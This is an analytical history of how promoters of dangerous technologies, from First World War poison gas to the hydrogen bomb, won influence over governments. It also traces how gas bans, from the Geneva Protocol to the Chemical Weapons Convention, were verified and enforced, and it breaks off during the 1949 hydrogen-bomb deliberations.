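# How the promoters of dangerous technologies win influence over governments, and whether bans on those technologies can be enforced

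## Why a willing minority can prevail

Poison gas, the hydrogen bomb, germ weapons and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence have all had promoters, meaning people or organisations that worked to get a dangerous technology developed. Some feared an enemy, others wanted a budget or a profit, and many expected the technology to do more good than harm. They were often a minority of the people who understood the subject, and they sometimes prevailed against most of the experts the government had consulted.

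That history raises two questions. How does a minority of specialists win over the decision makers (the officials, legislators and heads of government who can fund, permit or forbid a technology)? And if a minority can do that, what happens to a ban (a law, treaty or funding rule that forbids people to develop, make, test, hold or use the technology)? The questions are connected because the people who pushed a technology through are usually still around when somebody proposes to ban it.

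Promoters of dangerous technologies win influence partly through access, the chance to put a case to a decision maker in person, outside the official advisory process. A famous name can be nearly as effective. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the émigré physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter in 1939 to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, and had Albert Einstein sign it. Access explains only how one person gets a hearing, but several more general mechanisms can favour the willing minority, even when everyone involved is honest.

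### Adverse selection

Insurers call it adverse selection when the people most eager to buy a policy are the ones most likely to claim on it. In a technical field, the term describes how the field's make-up changes when cautious people leave and willing people stay.

Suppose 100 specialists know enough to advise on a project, and 20 favour it while 80 oppose it. If four in five of the opponents find the work distasteful and go elsewhere, 16 opponents and 20 supporters remain. An official who then asks the field for its view will find 56% in favour, up from 20% a year earlier, although nobody has changed their mind.

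Supporters come to outnumber opponents only if most of the opponents leave. If a project starts with 20 supporters and 80 opponents, and half of the opponents leave, the remaining 40 still outnumber the supporters two to one. More than three quarters must leave before the supporters are the majority. If the project starts with 10 supporters in 100, more than eight in nine opponents must leave. A smaller exodus can be enough if it is among the senior people whom officials would have called first.

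Opponents do not always leave by choice. After the Second World War, the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied, with some early success, for civilian control of nuclear work. But secrecy rules let the government decide which critics counted as informed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then pursued the federation's members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies, and officials cited national security to withhold relevant information from the members' lawyers.

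*Devil's Advocate*, an online essay replying to an appeal for people to stop advancing AI, argues that whether a worried specialist should stay depends on the size of the field. According to the essay, departures slow a field that is short of qualified people and may stop one that has not reached a critical mass, but once a field has enough people, they only make it less conscientious. A reply to the essay objects that companies employ people to build the technology, so even employees with scruples will build it while they keep the job. Neither side offers data, and the two claims are compatible. A doubter inside a weapons laboratory probably cannot stop the weapon, but can still tell officials that it is unnecessary or will not work, and officials lose that testimony if the doubter leaves.

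### The unilateralist's curse

Adverse selection matters when someone in authority asks for advice. In other situations, any one of many actors can go ahead without asking, so the balance of opinion hardly matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it.

Suppose each of N actors can carry out a harmful initiative alone. Each estimates the initiative's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each actor independently has probability p of wrongly getting a positive estimate, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 actors who each judge correctly 95% of the time (p = 0.05), this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

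The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of many estimates tends to be too high. This happens even though no one in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The calculation makes the strong assumption that the errors are independent. Twenty governments relying on the same intelligence report would tend to be wrong together, and if their errors were identical, the 64% would fall back to 5%.

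Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 Rotblat saw that uranium fission could lead to an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war came, fear of a German bomb changed Rotblat's mind, and by their account the conversations with colleagues that followed set off the British bomb project. This may overstate Rotblat's role, since Issues in Science and Technology reports that several British physicists were urging their government to secure uranium ore as early as April 1939. But their warnings fit the wider argument, because they show that one person's silence made little difference when so many others could raise the alarm.

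Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. In one version of their model, actors should proceed only if their estimate of an initiative's value exceeds 0.54 times the typical error when there are two of them, or the full typical error when there are four. In practice, the actors might vote or agree to pause, as American microbiologists did from mid-1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA work (splicing genes from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting can introduce adverse selection again, because people who thought an initiative bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among those who have the means therefore overcounts supporters.

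Critics have raised two objections to the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse isn't inherent to agents, since those who know they are fallible and allow for it act much more cautiously than the naive ones in the basic model. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the original paper's concession that history may not favour conformity, since dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may mainly remember the mavericks who succeeded. Even if the historical average is good, it offers little reassurance about technologies whose failures nobody can undo.

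The same arithmetic makes bans harder to bring into force. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, any one of them can block it, and the more signatories there are, the more likely it is that one will.

### Concentrated gains and captured regulators

Most dangerous technologies are too expensive for a lone enthusiast. Promoters need public money, or at least public permission. It is not obvious why a democracy should give a minority either.

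The usual explanation begins with the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A small group whose members each stand to gain a lot will organise, but a large group whose members each stand to lose a little mostly will not. George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers will out-organise consumers (ProMarket, 2021). His example in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was the American oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, hardly enough to make writing to Congress worthwhile, while the quotas were worth billions to the refiners.

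Stigler thought an informed public would have voted the quotas down. But citizens cannot vote on every such question, so they give their representatives wide discretion, and organised producers concentrate on influencing those representatives. The article's best-known thesis is that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

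This is called regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it is meant to oversee. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Another essay in ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, argues that Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, and Stigler himself allowed for exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. It is safer to treat capture as a risk and to show case by case that it has happened.

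Dangerous technologies are unusually exposed to the influence of a willing minority. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people typically expect an innovation's benefits, which arrive soon and go to identifiable owners, while the harms come late, often as a surprise, and fall on everybody. A weapons laboratory knows what it would lose from a ban, but the future victims of an accident do not know that they will be harmed. The article connects this pattern with a dilemma that the historian of science David Collingridge described. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controls. By the time they do, businesses and agencies have grown up around the technology and will defend it.

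### Experts with a stake in the answer

A decision maker who anticipates all of this still has to ask someone whether the technology works and how dangerous it is, and the people building it are very often the best able to answer.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes this process in American weapons buying. A programme manager worries first about the programme's survival, since a weapon that loses its funding early can never prove its worth. Full candour about problems would be self-defeating, so forecasts become more optimistic. The article calls it "strategic misrepresentation" when people deliberately distort predictions to win approval or money. Rivalry between the army, navy and air force adds to the pressure.

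In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, declared that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a system for shooting down missiles. A successor system opened a single site in 1975, and the government closed it within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it would work in a large attack. The navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before giving up in 2021. Outsiders cannot tell whether the manager of such a program was lying or had come to believe the sales pitch, but the difference matters little to the official who has to decide on the program.

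These promoters exaggerated what a weapon could do, which is not quite the same as playing down its dangers. But governments depend on promoters in both cases, and they depend on private companies too. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a thesis that draws on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, finds that the state relies on firms for access to cutting-edge commercial technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent technical reviews, and funding in stages with fixed points at which officials can refuse to continue. This should help where independent reviewers exist, but in a secret programme the only people with clearance may be those who built the technology.

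### The rival who will build it first

Promoters can also persuade officials who accept that a technology is terrible, by arguing that somebody worse will build it first. Opponents' evidence of the danger then helps the promoters, because the more dangerous the technology, the more alarming it is to think of an enemy having it alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. The model was designed with AI in mind but is meant to cover other technology races. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 −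 e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Setting the expected gain εse/µ equal to the expected loss ε/n gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

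With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose s = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If enmity (e) drops to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five run a 60% risk. In this example, knowing their own capabilities raises the risk for two fully hostile teams from 50% to 67%, whether or not they also know each other's.

The model partly supports the promoters, because a team in a race does have reason to hurry. But "we must build it because they will" is an argument for adding a team, and in this example going from one team to two raises the risk from zero to one half. The model does not let teams stay out or stop, so it cannot show whether a ban would be better. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams as a way out of the bad equilibrium, but do not model any.

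The argument also depends on a guess about the rival, and the rival's restraint can reinforce that guess. In 1939 Szilard urged physicists to withhold their fission results, and some journals eventually cooperated. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that an American journal was publishing fewer such papers, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder.

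### Innovation from below and from above

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared American and Soviet decisions in the 1950s on tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. His thesis, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, describes an American process in which scientists and military officials start a weapon from below and promote it, and point to an enemy to justify it only after it has strong support in the bureaucracy. Soviet centralisation and secrecy discouraged such initiative. Evangelista found in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) that new Soviet weapons came from the top, in response to developments abroad.

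*Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (Evangelista, 1989) applied the American half to missile defence. A year before President Ronald Reagan announced the "Star Wars" programme in March 1983, a research firm was already telling investors that missile defence was a major national priority, with funding up 57% in a year. Evangelista wrote that the initiative came mainly from physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories, above all the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California.

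The argument that a rival poses a threat is partly self-fulfilling. American promoters cite a Soviet threat, the Soviet leadership reacts to the American weapon, and the next promoters have a more convincing threat to cite. The pattern has exceptions, such as Kurchatov, a Soviet scientist who pushed from below, and it rests on two countries and mainly on nuclear weapons. Still, it suggests that promoters and their opponents have many routes to influence in an open political system, while a closed system has few, but anyone who gains access may move the whole state. This can favour restraint. Evangelista later concluded in *Unarmed Forces* that transnational groups at times nudged Soviet policy towards moderation by supplying information and ideas that the closed society lacked.

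### Reasons for doubt

Promoters of dangerous technologies are sometimes right. By April 1939, four months before the letter that Einstein signed, the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on the military uses of fission. Rotblat later decided that the German danger had been smaller than it looked and left the American bomb project, but nobody could have known that in 1939. Sceptics of new technology have also misjudged it. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its users had not formally established a need for it, and American forces now worry about depending on it too much. A minority's victory over expert advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the decision was bad.

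Leaders may also want the technology already and pick advisers who will say yes. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called missile defence so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to whatever problems arose. He does not sound like someone a physicist had to persuade. From the outside, a leader who was persuaded looks much like one who wanted expert support for a choice already made. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the leader wanted before the promoter gained access, and of whether dissenting advisers lost their posts before or after the decision.

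The choice of cases also skews the picture, because people write books about the hydrogen bomb and hardly anyone writes about the alarming proposal that a committee quietly turned down. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a good case that the record is better than the famous failures suggest. Rich democracies have cut many kinds of pollution, flying has become steadily safer, and even civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as the prime example of the dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. In most of these cases the technology went ahead under regulation, so they are weaker evidence about outright bans, but they do show that promoters don't always win.

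### What a ban forbids, and what makes it hold

The word "ban" covers several different prohibitions. A ban on use lets a state keep its weapons, and breaches tend to be public. A ban on possession requires the state to destroy its weapons, and someone must then check that none are left. A ban on production stops new supply but leaves existing stocks in place. A ban on testing also leaves existing weapons in place, but it makes new designs harder to trust. A ban on research applies earliest, before there is anything to stockpile.

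Violations of a ban can also be hardest to detect in research. The wartime bomb project needed enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to make its fissile material, which is a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a government can control the whole technology. Recombinant DNA work needed only a laboratory bench in a city. It was also dual use, meaning that the same techniques had both harmless and dangerous applications, so an inspector who found the equipment would learn very little. *Social Control of Technological Risks* still counts the risks of research among those that societies have managed relatively well. Both points can hold because control depends on who imposes it. A funder can set conditions for researchers who depend on its grants, as the US National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA in 1976, but a foreign government has no such hold over a secret laboratory.

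A ban needs both verification and enforcement, which people often confuse. Verification means finding out whether the parties are complying. Enforcement means making a party comply, or punishing it, once a breach is suspected or found. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* records that the Soviet Union accepted American scientists and seismic equipment on its territory when it suspended its underground nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987. This was verification without enforcement, because the instruments could have detected a test, but Moscow had stopped testing voluntarily and could resume at will.

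Within a country, inspection and enforcement usually come together. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research after residents had called for regular laboratory inspections. A local review board had worked out the rules under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules the city council would accept. The nearest international equivalent to that council is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If inspectors catch one of those five breaking a treaty, that member can block the Council from acting against it.

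## Poison gas: an army service that fought a treaty, and the ban that came later

When the First World War ended in November 1918, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service was less than five months old, and most Americans wanted it closed. Gas had caused more than a million casualties, including over 100,000 deaths, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a treaty history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Gas caused almost a third of American casualties. The army's chief of staff, Peyton March, thought gas was barbarous and opposed any future use.

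Amos Fries, the officer who had run American gas operations in France, set out to save the service. In September 1919 he gathered a few former gas officers to organise and pay for a publicity campaign (Faith 2010, *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government*). William Chadbourne formed a veterans' association to lobby congressmen, and Charles Richardson, who worked for a coal-products company, used his contacts in the chemical industry. The group wrote for newspapers, trade journals and its own weekly paper. According to Army Chemical Review, supporters told Congress that the country must prepare for another gas war or suffer the consequences, and that any other branch that took over the work would neglect it. Congress made the service a permanent branch of the army in the National Defense Act of 1920. Fries became its chief and held the post for nine years.

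Fries had to make gas sound terrifying to prove that the country needed a gas service. *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, a page from an online exhibition, argues that this fear also strengthened the demand for a ban.

The service also needed something to do in peacetime. It had success with insecticides and developed tear gas for crowd control, but its barnacle-repelling paint failed. On three successive days in May 1924, its officers shut President Calvin Coolidge in a chamber with a low level of chlorine to cure a cold. Coolidge reported that the cold had gone. The officers later gave the same treatment to 23 senators and 146 members of the House in a committee room on Capitol Hill. A University of Minnesota trial in 1925 found that patients who breathed chlorine recovered no faster than those who did not. Few promoters have had such access to a president and Congress, but it did not win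 Coolidge over, and less than two years later he sent the Senate a treaty against gas.

Fries treated opponents harshly. In December 1922 a librarian in the service began drawing a chart that linked women's organisations in a supposed communist conspiracy, and Fries sent copies to military and civilian agencies across the country. The accused groups included the American Home Economics Association and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which later published the pamphlet *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927). Faith finds that the chart provoked new attacks on the service but also damaged the women's groups for the rest of the decade.

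### The treaty in the Senate

Peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had outlawed asphyxiating gas and poisoned weapons, but both sides in the First World War used gas from 1915. In 1920 the new League of Nations consulted a commission made up entirely of military officers about gas. They answered that it was cruel, but no more so than some other methods of warfare if armies used it only against combatants, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) covers this history in detail.

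The United States then proposed a ban on using gas in war at a conference in Washington, and in March 1922 the Senate approved the resulting treaty by 72 votes to none. The treaty never took effect, because it needed every signatory's ratification and France disliked its rules on submarines. In 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the Americans proposed a ban on exporting gas for war. The conference turned this into a ban on use and, at Poland's suggestion, added bacteriological weapons. Delegates signed the resulting agreement, the Geneva Protocol, on 17 June.

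The American Chemical Society responded within seven weeks. More than a thousand members, meeting in Los Angeles, called the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). At least 500 of the society's members had been in the wartime gas service. The society lobbied every senator, and Edgar Fahs Smith, a chemist who had chaired a committee on gas at the Washington conference, visited Coolidge to argue against the Protocol.

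A dozen veterans' organisations petitioned against the treaty, which is surprising because many of their members had lived through gas attacks. But the American Legion's legislative committee called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, from the same online exhibition. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, said that 90% of its members would vote for the treaty. He had no poll to support this, and the Legion's leadership seems to have had none either.

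The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported favourably on the Protocol in June 1926. The full Senate did not debate it until December, almost eighteen months after the signing. William Borah, the committee's chairman, was the only senator to speak for it. James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee and acted as the gas service's spokesman, led the opposition. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and within days the State Department gave up and withdrew the Protocol without a vote. It stayed with the committee until President Harry Truman took it back in 1947.

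Almost the same ban had passed without a dissenting vote four years earlier. This was partly because the 1922 vote came only seven weeks after the signing, which left the service and its friends little time to organise. President Warren Harding's delegation had also commissioned an opinion poll and included a senator, whereas the Coolidge administration did almost nothing to prepare its case, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1969) pointed out in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*. The War and Navy departments leaned towards the treaty, but the White House never enlisted them. General John Pershing, the wartime commander, wrote to Borah in support of ratification, but the military did little else to help.

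Stigler argued that small groups organise more effectively than a diffuse public. His account fits this case well, except that a government agency did much of the lobbying, against its own president's policy.

### Testing the lobby's arguments

Fries's group judged how humane a weapon was by the share of its casualties who died. The army's surgeon general counted 70,552 American soldiers gassed, of whom 1,221 (1.7%) died. Shells and bullets killed a much larger share of the people they hit.

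Faith explains that the American figure is too low because it came from field hospitals, so it left out men who died of gas before they reached one. About 2,400 uncounted deaths would raise the rate to 5%. When the British questioned German prisoners in 1917, they heard of cases in which a quarter or more of German gas casualties had died, and a February 1918 summary of their findings bears Fries's name. Raising the American rate to a quarter would take almost 22,000 uncounted deaths, which is hard to believe. So gas probably did kill a smaller share of its American victims than shells did, but Fries had put his name to much higher death rates than his service advertised.

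Even a correct percentage would not settle the question. Soldiers had masks and training, which people in a city under air attack would have lacked. Armies also used gas alongside shells, so it added to the suffering of a battle rather than replacing something worse. The death rate does not measure what the survivors and the dying went through. Major A. Reid Moir, who had seen gas casualties, described men coughing up their lives in convulsions and called gas "not far from 'hellish.'"

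The lobby also argued that a ban would not bind an enemy. In *The Future of Chemical Warfare*, Fries and West (1921) wrote that Americans should not give up a powerful weapon that an outlaw nation would use whenever it expected to succeed. The failure of the Hague rules gave this argument some support. But the Protocol would have let the United States keep its gas and, with the reservation that many countries attached, use it against anyone who used gas first. The objection would have been much stronger against a ban on possession, which the Protocol did not include.

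A better version of the argument was the reasonable worry that Congress would not fund preparations for gas warfare if the country renounced it. The country did not renounce it, but Congress still provided little money. The service's budget averaged about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and fell to $800,000 in 1934.

### What the Protocol left legal

The Protocol forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their development, production, testing or storage, and it provides for neither verification nor enforcement. Zanders explains that it also worked as a contract among its parties. A party owed nothing to a state that had not joined, or to a colony or a rebel group, and a breach by one side released the other. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were among those that stated these limits when they joined, so in practice they had promised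 only not to use gas first.

Germany faced a stricter rule: the Versailles peace treaty forbade it to possess, make or import chemical weapons. It evaded the rule with Soviet help. From 1928 German and Soviet specialists tested gas together at Tomka, a secret site near Volsk on the Volga. The arrangement gave the Germans a proving ground they could not have at home, in return for sharing their expertise with the Red Army.

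The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in April 1928 and Germany in April 1929, according to the list of parties in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*. The work at Tomka went on for four more years. None of it breached the Protocol, so an inspector who found the site would have had no violation to report. The tests stopped in 1933 because Hitler had come to power and the two governments had fallen out.

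### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The American Chemical Society had told senators that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. (Nazi Germany did use gas for mass murder, killing Jews and others in enormous numbers in its extermination camps.)

Meselson credits each side's fear of retaliation, widespread abhorrence of gas, and soldiers' doubts that it was much use. He also credits the Protocol, which he thinks gave both sides a clear standard they could follow. Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances in 1939 that they would keep to it.

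In the following cases, a victim's ability to retaliate predicts whether gas was used, and membership of the Protocol does not. Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928 and Ethiopia joined in October 1935, four days after Italy invaded, but Italy still used gas on the Ethiopians. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind. Japan and the United States had no obligation to each other under the Protocol, yet neither used gas on any scale in the Pacific. In the 1980s Iraq, a party since 1931, used gas heavily against Iran, which had no comparable arsenal.

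Doubts about the military value of gas are harder to separate from the fear of retaliation. Masks and protective suits slow an army down, so neither side gains much by using gas first if both have it. But an attacker needs the suits mainly because the enemy may respond with gas. Germany had developed nerve agents that its enemies lacked, and still did not use them. Its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

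The treaty probably helped a little. In June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, and said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it. The phrase comes almost word for word from the Protocol, which the United States had not ratified. Meselson adds that "no gas" is an unusually easy rule to keep, because once armies accept some kinds of gas, no other limit is as simple.

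### How the American industry changed sides

The question of which chemicals the Protocol covered held up American ratification again. US forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and when President Richard Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate in 1970, his administration maintained that it covered neither. The Foreign Relations Committee rejected this reading. In 1974 President Gerald Ford's administration kept that reading but renounced the first use of both in war as policy, with some exceptions. The Senate then consented unanimously, and in January 1975 Ford ratified the Protocol together with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors.

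By then the American Chemical Society had reversed its position. Its president, Alan Nixon (1973), told the Senate committee that in September 1970 the society had replaced its resolution of 3 August 1925 with one supporting ratification. In 1973 it went further than the White House and endorsed ratification without qualification. About 70% of its members worked in industry, though no companies belonged to it.

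The companies took longer, and in the 1960s they were still lobbying against the Protocol and for more spending on chemical warfare. Then their military work began to hurt the rest of their business. Students held hundreds of demonstrations in 1966 and 1967 when Dow Chemical recruiters visited their campuses. Seven firms later paid about $180 million to settle a lawsuit over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made for use in Vietnam. Disasters unrelated to weapons further damaged the industry's reputation, above all the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

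By 1990 American companies were refusing to sell the army an ingredient for its new chemical shells. The industry was also helping diplomats negotiate a full ban, even though the ban's inspections would cost it money, and it took part in a trial inspection of a chemical plant.

The industry wanted to repair its reputation, which explains much of this, but it was also giving up very little. Chemical weapons work was worth tens of millions of dollars a year in the 1960s, while the industry's total output was worth $27.7 billion in 1960. The new treaty also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals changed their position in a similar way in the 1980s.

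The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. Chambers writes in *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* that the Senate overrode concerns from the chemical industry. Some firms may well have had concerns, but the industry's trade association was lobbying for the treaty.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans developing, making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to do these things, so it no longer has a right to answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons.

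In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani had told the League that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns because of what gas is made from. The same substances had ordinary commercial uses. To deal with this dual use, the convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use.

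Every party must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check the declarations and watch states destroy their weapons. In a normal year they also make roughly 240 routine visits to civilian plants, out of several thousand that are open to inspection.

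Routine visits cover only what a state has declared. For hidden sites, the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state may not refuse, though it may shield unrelated secrets. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest verification powers in any arms treaty, but no state had used it by 2025. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

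The destruction of declared stocks is the convention's clearest success. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive, and many Americans who lived near the stockpiles objected to incinerators. The delay caused far less alarm than a hidden stock would have, because inspectors could see what remained.

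Syria was a much harder test. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus killed 1,429 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed.

The declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. International investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several of them, including one at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one at Douma in 2018. In November 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the joint UN and OPCW investigation. The next year the convention's parties, none of which can veto its decisions, voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and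 France, in 2018. None of this made President Bashar al-Assad's government give a full account of its weapons. Inspectors began to reach suspected undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew his government in December 2024.

Verification worked reasonably well in Syria, because inspectors found the gaps in the declaration and investigators named the offender. But enforcement was weak as long as a permanent member of the Security Council protected the offender.

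In 2018 somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists, and in 2020 an agent from the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW confirmed the findings about the chemicals. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and Moscow denied involvement in both. Inspectors who look for arsenals and factories are unlikely to find the tiny quantity an assassin needs. In November 2024 the OPCW also confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained a riot-control agent. The convention lets police use such agents but forbids them as a method of warfare, which settles the argument that had delayed the Senate in the 1970s.

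The convention had 193 parties at the start of 2026. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, South Sudan and North Korea have not signed. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the convention's inspectors have no right to check.

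## The hydrogen bomb: how the official advisers were overruled, 1949 to 1954

Unlike Amos Fries, who was trying to save an existing army service, the people who promoted the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were mostly university scientists, and hardly anyone was working on the weapon they wanted. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion reaction in heavy forms of hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller had pursued the idea since 1942, but by his count only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in total. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that on 23 August 1949 even Teller put it last on a list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

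Six days later the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and President Harry Truman announced the news on 23 September. Physicists had predicted a Soviet bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but officials in Washington were still shocked when it came after four.

### The promoters' first month

Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he sent the other four a memo calling for a "quantum jump", an intensive effort on the Super, comparable if necessary to the wartime atomic bomb project. He also took the memo to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later.

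Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had reached the same conclusion independently. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez met Teller at Los Alamos on 7 October and McMahon in Washington on the 10th. They told McMahon that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. This was a guess, based on the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza being a leading expert on light elements and on the argument that a country behind in atomic bombs had every reason to skip to the next weapon. On 17 October McMahon passed the warning on to the commission, writing that there was "reason to fear" a top-priority Soviet programme. That month John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told the laboratory that American ignorance of Soviet work was almost complete.

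Lawrence had a small stake in the answer, since he hoped to build a large reactor to supply the project. But Galison and Bernstein find no big industrial interest behind the campaign, and they conclude that even the armed forces did not lobby very hard before Truman decided. Stigler's account of compact producer groups explains the gas lobby much better than this campaign. Lawrence and Alvarez instead had access to officials. Of the commissioners they visited, only the chairman, David Lilienthal, resisted, turning his chair round to look out of the window.

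### What the committee advised

The commission already had official advisers, the nine members of its General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was the chairman, and the commission had almost always followed the committee's advice on technical questions. Eight of the members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, and had written that he deplored the prospect of the Super but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

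The General Advisory Committee (1949) considered whether to pursue the Super with high priority, and reported on 30 October that "no member" would endorse the proposal. The bomb would need much better theory and a supply of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that had to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. The committee still gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Once it worked, its makers could enlarge it almost without limit by adding cheap deuterium.

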